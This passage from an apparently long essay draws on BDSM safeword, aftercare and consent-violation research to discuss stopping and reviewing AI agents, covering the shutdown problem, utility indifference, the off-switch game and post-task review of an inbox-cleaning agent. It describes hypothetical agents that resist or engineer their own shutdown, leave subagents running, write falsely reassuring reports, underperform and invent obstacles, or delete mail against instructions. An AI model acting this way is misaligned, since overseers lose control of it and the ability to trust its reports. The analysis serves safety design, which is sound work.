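Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of keeping a table of values. Most reinforcement learning for language models works this way. They also leave open the case of scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night. An agent that acts as though no stop is coming won't prepare for one, but a user would want it to finish copying a file before the shutdown and start nothing risky at 1:55.

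Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already chosen the right rewards, and the robot is supposed to learn nothing about its job from the button. That is reasonable when people press it only because of rain. A top in a BDSM scene can't assume that their own judgment of the scene is correct, and a top who learned nothing from hearing the safeword "red" would probably hear it again for the same reason.

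### Making an agent indifferent to the button

Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates when its developers try to correct it. It tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive the people making them. It also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it builds new systems. To study this in miniature, they ask for an agent with a shutdown button that meets five requirements:

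1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent the press.
3. It doesn't try to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

Designers can give an agent points for shutting down on command, but the right number is hard to choose. Suppose finishing the job is worth 10 points. If shutting down is worth 3, the agent gains by keeping people away from the shutdown button. If it is worth 15, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. At exactly 10, the agent has no reason to influence the button either way, but the points it can expect from finishing change as it works, so the shutdown reward will soon have to change too.

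*Utility indifference*, an idea of Armstrong's, keeps adjusting the number. After a press, the agent receives its points for shutting down properly plus a correction:

correction = points it expected if nobody pressed − points it expected for shutting down

On average, the agent then does equally well whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it will shut down when it observes a press, and that until then it behaves exactly like an agent that believes nobody will ever press the button.

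An agent that plans as though its stop button will stay unpressed has no reason to prepare for being stopped. If it runs a building project and writes the software for the heavy machinery, it won't spend any time making the machines respond to the button. Similarly, a top who was certain that nobody would ever say "red" would see no reason to keep safety shears within reach. The agent could also leave behind subagents that keep running after it has stopped.

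The second fault is that the agent can raise its expected score by arranging to be stopped after bad luck. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 points for heads and none for tails, so it expects 5. It could build a small arm that presses its own stop button whenever the coin lands tails. Every toss without a press would then be heads and score 10, and the correction would give the agent the same 10 after a press. The agent would now expect 10 points instead of 5, although the odds of heads haven't changed. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. On a long job, such an agent might arrange to be switched off whenever its results were poor.

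They conclude that no known method meets all five requirements, and add that "shut down" is hard to define in the middle of a task. Immediately halting the machinery on a building site could injure people nearby, while dismantling everything safely might keep part of the agent running for days.

### No preference about when to stop

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) makes the difficulty more precise by proving three theorems about agents that meet some fairly ordinary conditions. Roughly, an agent that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause one. An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have such a preference. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later. This is awkward for long-running agents,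 because a job that takes days needs patience.

One way to avoid the theorems' conclusions is to design an agent that violates one of their conditions. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes agents with incomplete preferences. He gives the example of a person who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. This person may prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint, yet still have no preference between mint with chips and pistachio.

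Thornley proposes that agents satisfy POST, or "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent from start to shutdown. Among lives of the same length, the agent prefers those in which it does its job better. Between lives of different lengths, it has no preference, however good or bad they are, and chooses at random. With some further conditions, this makes the agent plan as though it couldn't affect when it will shut down, so it won't sacrifice anything to delay shutdown. Thornley argues that this would hold even for an agent with a bad goal, such as turning everything into paperclips. He calls the idea a third line of defence, in case developers fail to make either an agent that always does what people want or one that reliably dislikes resisting shutdown.

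To train such an agent, developers give it less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length and hide the lengths of its earlier runs. The agent then can't follow a fixed pattern, so it has to choose at random. One worry is that an agent with gaps in its preferences could accept a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had free, and might fill the gaps to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid such a series of trades by making a plan and sticking to it.

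Thorstad discusses a 2026 experiment by Cullen and colleagues, who used this training on simple agents that move around a grid and collect coins. The agents can also step on a button that makes the game longer. They learned to vary the length of their games almost perfectly at random, and they collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length. These agents are far simpler than a language model, so the experiment shows only that the training works in a small setting.

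Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents perform worse. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers two, an ordinary agent lengthens the game and collects two, while a neutral agent does so half the time and averages 1.5. If the long game offers 100 coins, the neutral agent still chooses at random and averages 50.5. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness does not count this loss. In an overnight job, a neutral agent might have no reason to warn its user that the laptop was about to run out of power.

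Neutrality also removes a reason for the agent to resist being stopped, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to comply. Thornley assumes that a working button shuts the agent down, so developers still need a harness or something like it to carry out the shutdown. If the agent gave up nothing by blocking a stop, it might also block one by chance.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) instead proposes AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. It argues that this would avoid some dangerous side goals and provide a trip wire, because a system that became able to reach its own off switch would use it. It also defends the proposal against the worry that such an AI would manipulate people into switching it off.

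### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats a stop as information, which none of these proposals does. It models an agent whose only aim is to benefit a person but which isn't sure what would benefit them. The agent can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the agent off.

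Suppose an agent thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the user and a 40% chance of being worth −20. The user knows which it is.

| Agent's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
| Switch itself off | Nothing happens | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Waiting is the better choice because the user allows the good action and stops the bad one. The agent gains nothing by disabling its off switch, since a stop only prevents actions it wouldn't want to take. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent that aims to do what the user wants never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it strictly gains whenever the action might be either good or bad. A caring top has much the same reason to welcome a safeword, because they learn something about the bottom that they couldn't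 see.

People make mistakes, though. If the user judges wrongly with chance *e*, whether the action is good or bad, the value of waiting becomes

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−20) = 6 − 14*e*.

When *e* is below 3/7 (about 43%), this is better than switching off. Above that, the agent serves the user best by dropping the action.

The more confident an agent is, the less user error it takes to make acting without asking the better choice. If the agent puts the chance of a good action at 90%, acting without asking is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9 − 11*e*. Once the user's error rate *e* exceeds 2/11, or about 18%, the agent does better by acting without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give its passenger an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes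 that an agent has less incentive to defer when it is too sure of what a person wants and knows the person to be irrational.

For the case where the agent's uncertainty follows a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for how much the agent gains by deferring, compared with its next best option:

gain = *σ*² × *R* − |*μ*| × *C*

*μ* is the agent's best estimate of the action's value and *σ*² is its uncertainty about that estimate. *R* measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's real value, and *C* is the chance that they overrule the agent's best guess. If the person decides by tossing a coin, *R* is zero and deferring can't help, because the agent learns nothing about the person's wishes from a random stop.

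### When the judge isn't paying attention

The 6 − 14*e* formula assumes that the user wrongly blocks good actions as often as they wrongly allow bad ones. A user with approval fatigue mostly makes the mistake of allowing bad actions. Suppose the user approves every good action and catches a share *s* of the bad ones. In the original example, waiting is then worth 6 − 8 × (1 − *s*), or 8*s* − 2. The catch rates below come from the studies of check-ins described earlier, but the payoffs are made up.

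| Person judging | Bad actions caught (*s*) | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 100% | 6 |
| Yan's participants, deciding every action | 60% | 2.8 |
| Anthropic's testers overall | 13.6% | −0.9 |
| Somebody who approves everything | 0% | −2 |

Waiting is better than switching off only if the user catches more than a quarter of the bad actions. With a user like the average tester, an agent that cared about the user's interests would drop the action without asking. If it asked anyway, the approval would give it very little information, and it shouldn't treat a quick "yes" as proof that the action is safe.

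However, inattention of this kind doesn't give the agent a reason to escape oversight. Even if the user approves everything, waiting for approval is exactly as good as acting alone. An agent gains by evading the off switch only when it expects people to stop good work often enough to outweigh the harm they prevent. A user might therefore tempt it to do so by repeatedly stopping work for no good reason, or for reasons the agent can't see.

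Developers can't solve this just by making agents more uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent created the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that excess uncertainty reduced this value more when the agent had many options. Their model also assumes that the agent can learn only from the person's decision. An agent with another source of information might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it wanted to know, and then decide for itself.

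Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty doesn't help if the agent is uncertain about the wrong question. They imagine an agent that is told to maximise people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know whether opiates or stimulants would work better. It would study people to find out, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) tries to combine uncertainty with the incomplete preferences that Thornley favours. One of its requirements is that an agent's preferences about what to do and its preferences about being shut down should be independent of each other.

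### When the agent knows something the user doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the agent knows, but a user who has been out all day doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent may then do better by acting without asking, even if the user is perfectly rational and the two want the same thing.

In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows which version its deletion code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of zero.

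| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The agent does better if it asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since the worst result of running old code is a harmless failure. This is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 on average.

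The agent asks about the code that could crash the computer and goes ahead with the code that can't. This isn't defiance, and it is close to the rule of asking before irreversible steps. The outcome improves further if the agent can explain itself. If its prompt read "This code is for version 2.0", the user could decide correctly every time, and always asking would be worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. This agrees with the paper's general result that if one side can pass on everything it knows, the other can safely make the decision.

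Partial improvements are less predictable. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the user more information, giving the agent less, or letting the two exchange limited messages can sometimes make the best plan involve less asking. They assume that the user is rational, that the game lasts one step and that asking has no drawbacks, which isn't true with a real user.

### Stopping because somebody asked

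In the off-switch game, the agent defers because the user probably knows better. A top who accepted safewords only for that reason would be unsafe, since they might ignore "red" whenever they felt sure the bottom was fine. Even a loving partner who is convinced they know best may talk someone out of using the word at all.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) makes a similar argument about AI. An agent that values people's welfare has reason not to harm them. But if it treats its goal as settled and doesn't expect people's corrections to improve its work, then their power to stop it is only a risk to the goal. It can reduce that risk without hurting anyone, for example by writing reports so reassuring that nobody thinks to intervene.

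Even if this did harm the people in charge, it would barely change the total under a goal that adds up everyone's welfare. When ten people out of ten million can stop an agent, their welfare makes up only a millionth of that total. This part of the argument doesn't apply to a personal agent with a single user, who both holds the off switch and is the person whose welfare counts, though the reassuring reports are still a danger there. Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how many real systems treat their goals as settled, and that the argument fails for agents that expect oversight to be useful.

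Thorstad suggests a reason to stop that is closer to the top's respect for the bottom's decision. His dog picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it than not, but drops it when told to. The dog's preference depends on whether anyone has asked. An agent could similarly prefer finishing a job to stopping, but prefer stopping once someone has asked it to. The request is evidence that something may be wrong, as in the off-switch game, and it also makes carrying on an act of disobedience. Thorstad argues that Thornley's first theorem leaves out the disobedience, because it assumes that an agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button.

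Thornley would reply that such a preference is hard to train reliably, because what counts as resisting a stop depends on what people want. Manipulating a user to avoid an early shutdown counts as resisting, for example, but avoiding one by doing good work does not. Thorstad thinks an agent can fall well short of perfect obedience and still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe, but he is writing about stops that would prevent the end of humanity. A user whose agent is deleting their emails needs it to obey in small matters too, and obeying most of the time would not be good enough.

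A mistaken stop does so little harm in an inbox agent's case that the agent could simply stop when told to, without calculating whether its user is likely to be right. The calculation matters more where stopping is itself dangerous, as it might be for the toddler's car on a motorway, which would still have to find somewhere safe to pull over.

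## Review after the task

After an interruption, someone has to check on whoever needed the stop and find out why they needed it. In BDSM, aftercare does both, whether the scene ended as planned or someone stopped it with the safeword "red".

### What partners do after a scene

BISH's *Aftercare*, a guide by the sex educator Justin Hancock, starts with physical needs. The partners remove any restraints, look after injuries, drink, eat, rest and get warm. Many also want a hug and reassurance. Hancock borrows triage from medicine, so if one partner would like a cuddle and the other badly needs water, the water comes first. The top usually does more at the start because they are in a better state to fetch a blanket, but tops can need care too.

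People often have to wait to talk about the scene, because straight afterwards they may not be able to say much or may not know yet what they think. Over the next couple of days they discuss what was good and what to change. Kilian, one of seven men in Schorstein's *(After-)Caring masculinity?* (2022), a German interview study, contacts his partners the next day. Most are fine, but he keeps time free for a walk or a phone call in case they aren't.

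One reason for the later contact is "drop", a low mood that can come days after a scene. *Black and Blues* (Sprott and Randall, 2016) illustrates it with two composite cases based on several clients' experiences. A woman feels sad and insecure a couple of days after one of the best scenes of her relationship. A man comes home happy from his first weekend event, but a few days later he can't concentrate or enjoy anything.

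Practitioners tend to explain drop as the body's stress hormones and natural painkillers wearing off. Sprott and Randall say that nobody has tested this, even for the exhaustion some people feel right after a scene, and that such changes take minutes rather than days. They suggest that late drop is closer to grief for an experience that is over, or to the unease people feel when their view of themselves is changing. They compare it to the low mood of some actors when a show closes and some athletes after the Olympics.

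### How good the evidence is

Sprott and Randall offer a theory but no figures on how many people experience drop. Hormone research has not filled the gap. PsyPost (2020) describes a study of 35 couples who played for 30 to 90 minutes at a sex club. The researchers took their last blood sample 15 minutes after the couples finished, which is far too early to study a mood that comes days later.

Research on aftercare consists mostly of small interview studies. In *Caring about Aftercare*, an undergraduate thesis by Fuentes (2019), eight of eleven practitioners rated it mostly to largely important in their lives. Mercer (2024), in *How was That for You?*, interviewed 40 tops in the United States and found that they also used aftercare to manage the impression they left on their partners, the wider community and themselves. These studies show that people value aftercare and describe how they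 use it, but they can't show whether it prevents drop, because none compares people who received it with similar people who didn't.

Dunkley and Brotto (2019) warn that people who practise BDSM harmfully or without full consent may not volunteer for research, or may answer untruthfully. They add that researchers in this field tend to be advocates of BDSM, which may influence what they ask and publish.

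Other fields have studied debriefing after difficult events for longer, with mixed results. *A Supervision Framework for Task-Shared Mental Health Workers* notes that single debriefing sessions after a trauma have proved ineffective for emergency responders and health workers. *A systematic scoping review on the evidence behind debriefing practices* found 65 papers that stated no clear debriefing strategy and 91 that did not report who led the debriefing, so it is often hard to tell what the researchers evaluated. These findings concern people's emotional well-being, so they don't count against debriefings meant to establish facts.

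### Care for the person and learning for next time

Aftercare looks after people who may be tired, sore or shaken, and it helps them do better next time. Psychiatric hospitals also combine these two functions. *Debriefing after incidents and restrictive practices* (Walls, Lindner et al., 2025) cites the Council of Europe's model mental health act, which calls for staff to talk with a patient after using restrictive practices, to reach a common understanding of what happened and consider how to prevent it from happening again.

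The learning function carries over to agents fairly well, but only some of the care does. The table sets out the counterparts by analogy.

| In aftercare | After a delegated task |
|---|---|
| Removing restraints | Removing the agent's access |
| Treating injuries | Restoring what the agent damaged |
| Reassurance | Accurate confirmation that the work has ended |
| Water, warmth and touch | No counterpart |
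| Talking about what went well or badly | Reviewing the record and changing the limits |
| Contact some days later | A second look for late harm |

Users don't normally need comforting after an inbox clean-up. A user who has lost ten years of emails may well need it, but a friend can do that better than the software that deleted them. Sympathetic wording from the agent could even do harm if it makes the user less likely to check what is missing.

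### Removing the agent's access

In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026), Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues propose a list of preferences that users should be able to set and that companies should have to respect. Three of them concern what happens after a task. Applied to the inbox agent, they would work like this:

| Preference | What the agent may still do | What it may not do |
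|---|---|---|
| No presence after the task | Nothing, until the user starts or installs it again | Keep its access, connections or scheduled jobs |
| No unprompted activity | Stay available in the mail program | Watch the inbox, run jobs at night or send reminders |
| No wider scope | Go on sorting newsletters every night | Move on to the calendar or gain new access |

Each preference includes the less strict ones. The strictest, removing the agent, would also deal with approvals that outlast their task, but it applies only if the user asks for it. Kochar and colleagues want strict defaults for personal data, which an agent could keep only as long as the task required, though they leave open whether the agent's presence should also end by default. For a job with a clear end, such as clearing out old newsletters, removal seems the better default, since a user is unlikely to look for a setting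 once the job is done.

Eight prototypes test parts of the list. In one, a user has agreed to let a productivity assistant read files and search the web. Six months later, an update adds a tool for sending email and another that tracks the user's behaviour. A check keeps both tools off until the user decides whether to allow them. Without it, the assistant could use them immediately, as if the original agreement covered them. None of the prototypes tests complete removal after a task, which remains a proposal.

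Users also need a way to confirm the removal. Kochar and colleagues point out that people can inspect an agent on their own computer but have to trust the company when the agent runs in the cloud. Users can partly check for themselves through the services the agent used. Many mail services list the programs connected to an account, and the user can delete the agent from that list without help from the agent's maker. It also helps to check mail filters and forwarding addresses, because they keep working after the program that created them is gone.

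Complete removal conflicts with the part of aftercare that takes place some days later, because an agent that has lost its access can't return after a week to ask whether anything is missing. The middle preference also rules out check-ins. A reminder in the user's own calendar, with a link to the record of the job, avoids this problem. It is also better than a message from the company asking how things went, because people who have a problem may not answer. In *To Intervene or Not to Intervene*, an experiment that deceived people to see whether they would step in as bystanders, two participants were upset afterwards and spoke to a professional on site. The lead researcher emailed all participants three days later to ask how they were. Neither of the two replied, and nobody followed up.

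### What a review should contain

Many software practitioners already check an agent's work afterwards. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 74% said they review an agent's changes by hand, and 67% said they read its logs or its account of its reasoning. Of those who answered the permission questions, 58% wanted a lasting record or audit log. One interviewee asked for "everything to always be logged somewhere", and another imagined a map of the file system with the agent's path drawn on it.

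A complete log isn't a review, though. In the same survey, 42% said they sometimes cut short or skip the agent's reasoning because of time, tiredness or the sheer amount of it. One interviewee with three hours left before a deadline planned to read nothing, test the result and ship it. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should make the important parts easier to find. A useful review should therefore fit on one page and answer six questions:

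1. What did the agent do? Totals by type of action are enough, with the full list a click away.
2. What did it skip? A user who sees a tidy result may assume that the agent finished the job.
3. Which limits did it approach? A refused attempt did no harm, but several attempts at the same limit suggest that the agent misunderstood the task or that the limit was badly drawn.
4. Which questions did nobody answer? The user may never have seen them.
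5. What can't the user undo, and when does the chance to undo the rest run out?
6. Which grants, connections and scheduled jobs remain?

Triage suggests putting the last two first on the page, since they are the ones that get worse with waiting.

### Why the agent's own report is not enough

The easiest way to produce such a page is to ask the agent to write it, but the agent is the worst source for some of the answers. Suppose an agent does worse work on one kind of task than on another and doesn't disclose it. It might abandon a working solution and then report an obstacle that doesn't exist.

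A person reading a single report would be unlikely to notice a gap between the agent's results on the two kinds of task. If the tasks are hard and the agent often fails at both kinds, one more failure with a plausible excuse looks normal. The gap would appear only if somebody compared results on many matched tasks, which hardly any user will do.

This possibility gives users a reason to be most suspicious of the answer to the second question, about what the agent skipped. "I could not do this because the server refused" reads the same whether the server refused or the agent invented the obstacle. This doesn't mean that everyday reports are usually false.

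An agent's report can also be wrong for more ordinary reasons. A summary made during compaction may have dropped the step in question. For its subagents' work, the agent has only their reports to go on. It may also leave out something it was told, as agents in Munirathinam's trials left out a plain warning. Practitioners seem to have noticed such errors, since 63% of those Salerno and colleagues surveyed doubted that agents were taking the actions they claimed. One interviewee steps in whenever an agent "claims to have done something but doesn't show me the changes".

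People are not reliable judges of their own work either. Georg, a top in Schorstein's study, first said that he almost always notices when his partner needs aftercare, then became less sure as he talked. He wanted to provide good aftercare, but he needed his partner to tell him that it had sometimes been too short.

### What independent records can add

Schori and colleagues describe how hard it is for forensic doctors to reconstruct a death during a scene. The surviving partner is usually the only witness and may be in shock, ashamed or afraid, and may have removed equipment before anyone arrived. They advise investigators to look for video recordings and other material as well. An agent's user can likewise collect evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account:

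| Record | What it can settle | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The harness's log of tool calls | What the agent asked for, and what the harness ran or refused | Effects that came later, and anything that bypassed the harness |
| The service's own history | What changed in the account, and when | Often, what the agent only read |
| A comparison of before and after | The net change, whoever made it | Anything changed and changed back, or copied elsewhere |
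| The agent's report | The reasons it gives for its choices | Whether those reasons are true |

The harness has to write its log somewhere the agent can't edit, or the log is no more reliable than the agent's own report. Even then, none of these records would expose deliberately poor work, because they don't show what the agent could have done. To detect that, a person or a different model has to redo a sample of the skipped items.

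More records also mean less privacy. Kochar and colleagues propose that a company may create and keep a record of an agent's actions only as far as the task requires, which seems to conflict with the practitioners' wish for a permanent log. Their scheme still allows for one, because users can ask for data to stay visible to them after the task without letting the company use it for anything else. At present, users have little say over who reads such records. Only six of the 30 products that the researchers audited in October 2026 documented a way to opt out of review by the company's staff or contractors. In a prototype where an agent researched a phone on eight websites, the sites that followed the user's preference stopped logging the visits, but the AI model provider's log stayed basically the same.

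A record also has to last long enough to be useful. According to the audit, Google's Gemini keeps temporary chats for 72 hours and Perplexity keeps incognito threads for 24 hours. Those chat features are meant to be short-lived, but an agent's log kept for the same time would be gone before a review a week later.

### Apology and repair

The agent that deleted Yue's mail later acknowledged that it had broken her instruction, but this did not restore the mail. A person's apology can have value in itself, partly because the person may feel bound by it the next time. A model starts its next run with whatever is in its working text, so its apology does not constrain later runs unless someone changes a rule in the harness.

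BDSM has a similar problem. BISH says that aftercare doesn't replace the care partners owe each other before and during a scene. A top who ignores a limit has still ignored it, even if they are tender afterwards. Mercer found that tops use aftercare to manage impressions, which is a reason for some caution, because a warm ending could make a bad scene easier to excuse.

After a breach, a user needs to know what the agent did, what has been restored, what is lost, and what will stop it from happening again. For example, the agent could report, "I deleted 212 messages after you told me to wait. The harness has restored 180. The other 32 are gone, and their senders and dates are listed below. Deletion is now blocked." An apology such as "I'm sorry, I should have waited for your approval" could be added as a courtesy, but it can't replace this information. The user should be able to check every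 number in the report against the mail service.

### Reviewing an inbox clean-up

Suppose the job on the limit sheet ends on Friday at 6 p.m. The inbox held 9,000 messages at the start, and 260 more arrived during the week. The harness produces a one-page review that marks the source of each entry. The numbers are invented, and nobody has tested the format.

| Question | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
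| What remains? | The agent's permissions have expired, but it is still on the list of connected programs. No filters or scheduled jobs. | Mail service |
| What can't be undone? | The trash deletes 40 messages for good in 28 days. The user can rejoin six mailing lists but won't get the issues they miss. | Mail service |
| What was done? | 3,200 newsletters archived, 40 messages moved to the trash, six lists cancelled | Harness log |
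| What was skipped? | 120 newsletters, because "the sender may matter" | Agent's report, unchecked |
| Which limits came up? | One attempt to open "Medical" and two to write to senders, all refused | Harness log |
| What went unanswered? | Whether to trash 25 messages from a shop that has closed | Harness log |
| Do the totals match? | 6,020 messages expected in the inbox, 5,970 found | Comparison |

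The user first removes the agent from the list of connected programs, which takes a minute, and then checks the totals. The expected figure is 9,000 + 260 − 3,200 − 40 = 6,020, so 50 messages are unaccounted for, the size of one batch. The log shows that a batch timed out on Thursday. The harness recorded it as failed, but the mail service had archived it. The agent's report would have contained the same error, and the user could correct it only by checking the mailbox.

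Next the user opens a dozen of the 120 skipped newsletters to see whether the agent's reason makes sense. Sampling works less well for the archive. If the user reads 50 of the 3,250 archived messages at random and finds no mistakes, up to about 6% of the 3,250, nearly 200 messages, could still be mistakes (at 95% confidence). Searching the archive for people in the address book is quicker and more likely to turn up a friend's letter. The unanswered question needs no action, since the 25 messages are still in the inbox. For the next job, the user adds a rule exempting all contacts, and the request now says that the agent shouldn't write to anyone.

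The user checks again a week later, prompted by a calendar reminder, when some mistakes have had time to show. Scrolling through the 40 messages in the trash, this time without a prompt waiting for an answer, the user notices that one that looked like advertising on Wednesday contains the tickets for a concert in six weeks. It would have been permanently deleted in another 21 days, well before the user went looking for it.

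The cancelled mailing lists are harder to check because the user can't search for messages that never arrived. The user learns from another parent that one of the six lists, which belonged to a school, also carried notices of early closing, and rejoins it. The user might not miss a monthly list for weeks, so they also set another reminder for two days before the trash empties.

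## How often these safeguards fail and who answers for it

Copying BDSM procedures makes sense only if they work for the people who use them. Nobody has tested this with a controlled comparison. The closest evidence comes from practitioners' own surveys, in which around three in ten respondents said someone had broken an agreed limit or ignored a safeword.

### What practitioners report

Two large online surveys date from 2012 and 2014. The NCSF recruited people for both through the websites and mailing lists of its members and partner groups. The National Coalition for Sexual Freedom's *Consent Standards in the Kink Communities* (2019) compares the answers:

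| | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 5,667 | 4,598 |
| Somebody violated an agreed limit | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Somebody ignored a safeword or silent signal | 14.9% | 13.1% |
| Either or both | 33% | 29% |

The lower figures in 2014 may not reflect any improvement, because recruitment changed. In 2012, 72% of respondents had heard about the survey on FetLife, a social network for people interested in BDSM, compared with fewer than half in 2014.

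About 1,000 people in the 2014 survey described one violation in detail, according to the National Coalition for Sexual Freedom. Most had followed the usual procedure, and 60% had negotiated in person beforehand. In 23% of cases the other person tried to renegotiate the limits during the activity, and only half of those who faced this said they were of sound mind at the time. These findings support the rule against adding activities during a scene.

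About a third of those reporting violations blamed an accident, a misunderstanding or a lack of skill, and clearer signals might have prevented some of these cases. They would have done much less for the 33% who described manipulation or coercion, or the 26% who said a predator had attacked them, because a safeword only works if the top is willing to comply.

Only 3% of respondents said they had violated somebody's limits, and 1% said they had ignored a safeword. Of those who explained why they had violated a limit, 24% called it part of the couple's usual dynamic, but only 7% of the people whose limits were violated gave that explanation. One person can violate the limits of several others, and violators may avoid such surveys, so the number of people reporting each side needn't match. But the difference in explanations is a good reason not to rely on the account of the person who acted,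 and the same problem applies to an agent's report on its own work.

### From people to scenes

These percentages count people who have ever had such an experience, so a designer can't use them to calculate how often a safeword fails. Suppose every respondent in 2014 had used a safeword twice, and each use was equally likely to go unheeded. A failure rate of about 7% per use would then produce the 13.1% in the table. If everyone had used one twenty times, a rate of 0.7% would produce the same figure. The survey has no count of safeword uses, so its results fit either rate.

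The percentages may be too high, because a survey about consent violations attracts people who have experienced one. They may also be too low, because people who left BDSM after a bad experience probably never saw the survey.

There is also no proper comparison group. Bowling and Cramer's *2020 Consent Survey Report* surveyed nearly 3,000 people from kink, polyamorous, swinger and similar communities. It gives sexual assault rates of 25% inside those communities and 34% outside them. This doesn't establish that the communities are safer, because the rates don't account for how much time people spent in each setting.

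Some practitioners agree to scenes in which they give up the right to withdraw until the end, which usually takes a lot of preparation. In the 2014 survey, 22% of people who had done this had experienced a violated limit in some scene, compared with 29% of those who hadn't. The NCSF suggests that the extra negotiation may have protected them, but they could also be more experienced or choose their partners differently, and someone who has given up the right to withdraw may be slower to call anything a violation.

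### Deaths despite preparation

Schori and colleagues cite a German series of 16,437 autopsies over 25 years, which included three deaths from BDSM with a partner (0.018%). Solitary sexual practices accounted for about seven times as many deaths. The risk per scene can't be calculated from autopsies, but fatal accidents seem to be very rare.

The 17 published deaths in their review are still troubling, because many of the people involved had prepared. In nine cases both partners were experienced. In two, practitioners had instructed their partners and taught them resuscitation beforehand. Another death happened during a rope suspension that linked two women who had both attended classes. When one fainted, the ropes kept the other off the ground. A man was there to watch, but he had no knife and couldn't get them down. One woman died and the other fell into a coma.

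These deaths don't show that experience and preparation are useless, because doctors tend to publish unusual deaths and nobody knows how many prepared couples did the same things without harm. In nine of the 14 cases with test results, at least one partner had taken alcohol or drugs, which BDSM communities advise against. Schori and colleagues believe that practitioners can reduce the risk by following their communities' safeguards, which is plausible but can't be tested with a collection of deaths.

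Pressure on the neck caused most of these deaths, and many practitioners take that risk with little preparation. Moxie, Wright and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,700 members of kink and related communities for *Choking Survey Report*, and 88% had tried choking. 47% had received no safety or consent information before the first time, and 36% had no plan in case something went wrong. Only about a fifth said they discussed the health risks thoroughly beforehand. Of people who only applied the pressure, 31% rated the risk of unconsciousness as high, compared with 40% of people who only received it.

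Moxie and colleagues conclude that there is no safe way to do this, and some communities ban it. A ban is the sensible response when a failure is fatal and may also leave the person unable to signal. The equivalent for an agent is to have the harness block an action outright, however good the stop button is.

### How clubs enforce their rules

In BDSM communities, people outside a scene help enforce consent. Galilee-Belfer, in *BDSM, Kink, and Consent*, compared the published rules of American clubs with the law where they operate. Many clubs have monitors who supervise the space and make sure people honour safewords. One club in South Carolina also recognises a "social safeword". If somebody says "please leave me alone", the other person must end the conversation and not hover nearby, even if the two never negotiated anything.

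The clubs handle complaints themselves, usually through elected senior members. Their procedures vary a lot. One club in California gives an accused member 15 days' notice and the right to question the accusers. At another, the event's host or the club's owner investigates. Every club can expel a member, and some can also warn or suspend them, watch them more closely at events, or require them to review the rules.

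Galilee-Belfer argues that such systems act quickly and can handle matters too small for a court, such as an unwanted hug. But the study covers only clubs that post their rules online, and it compares the rules without examining how clubs apply them.

In the 2014 survey, only a quarter of the people whose limits or safeword were violated at a group's event or a private party told the organisers, and a third of those said the organisers were no help at all. Most violations (58%) took place in somebody's home, but only one of the clubs that Galilee-Belfer studied claimed the right to consider complaints about what happens outside the club.

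Communities also rely on warnings about individuals. Educators advise people to ask for references before playing with somebody new, but only 28% of those who described a violation had asked for them. Of the references they received, 82% were favourable or neutral. References may work better than these figures suggest, because the survey couldn't include scenes that people avoided after a bad reference.

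Critics say that communities protect popular members, and the survey gives this some support. One in five violators held a leadership role at the time. Among people who explained why they hadn't reported a violation at an event, 17% said an organiser was involved. The NCSF warns that groups won't hear about violations if people believe the violator is closer to the organisers than they are themselves. We can't tell whether leaders are more dangerous than other partners, because the survey doesn't give the share of all scenes that involve a leader.

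Organisers also have information that could harm a member. Most respondents (71%) weren't comfortable discussing BDSM with family or colleagues. In a recent summary of requests for help, the National Coalition for Sexual Freedom counted nine people who said community organisers had exposed their involvement. Someone who depends on an organiser's discretion may hesitate to accuse the organiser's friend.

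### What courts make of consent to injury

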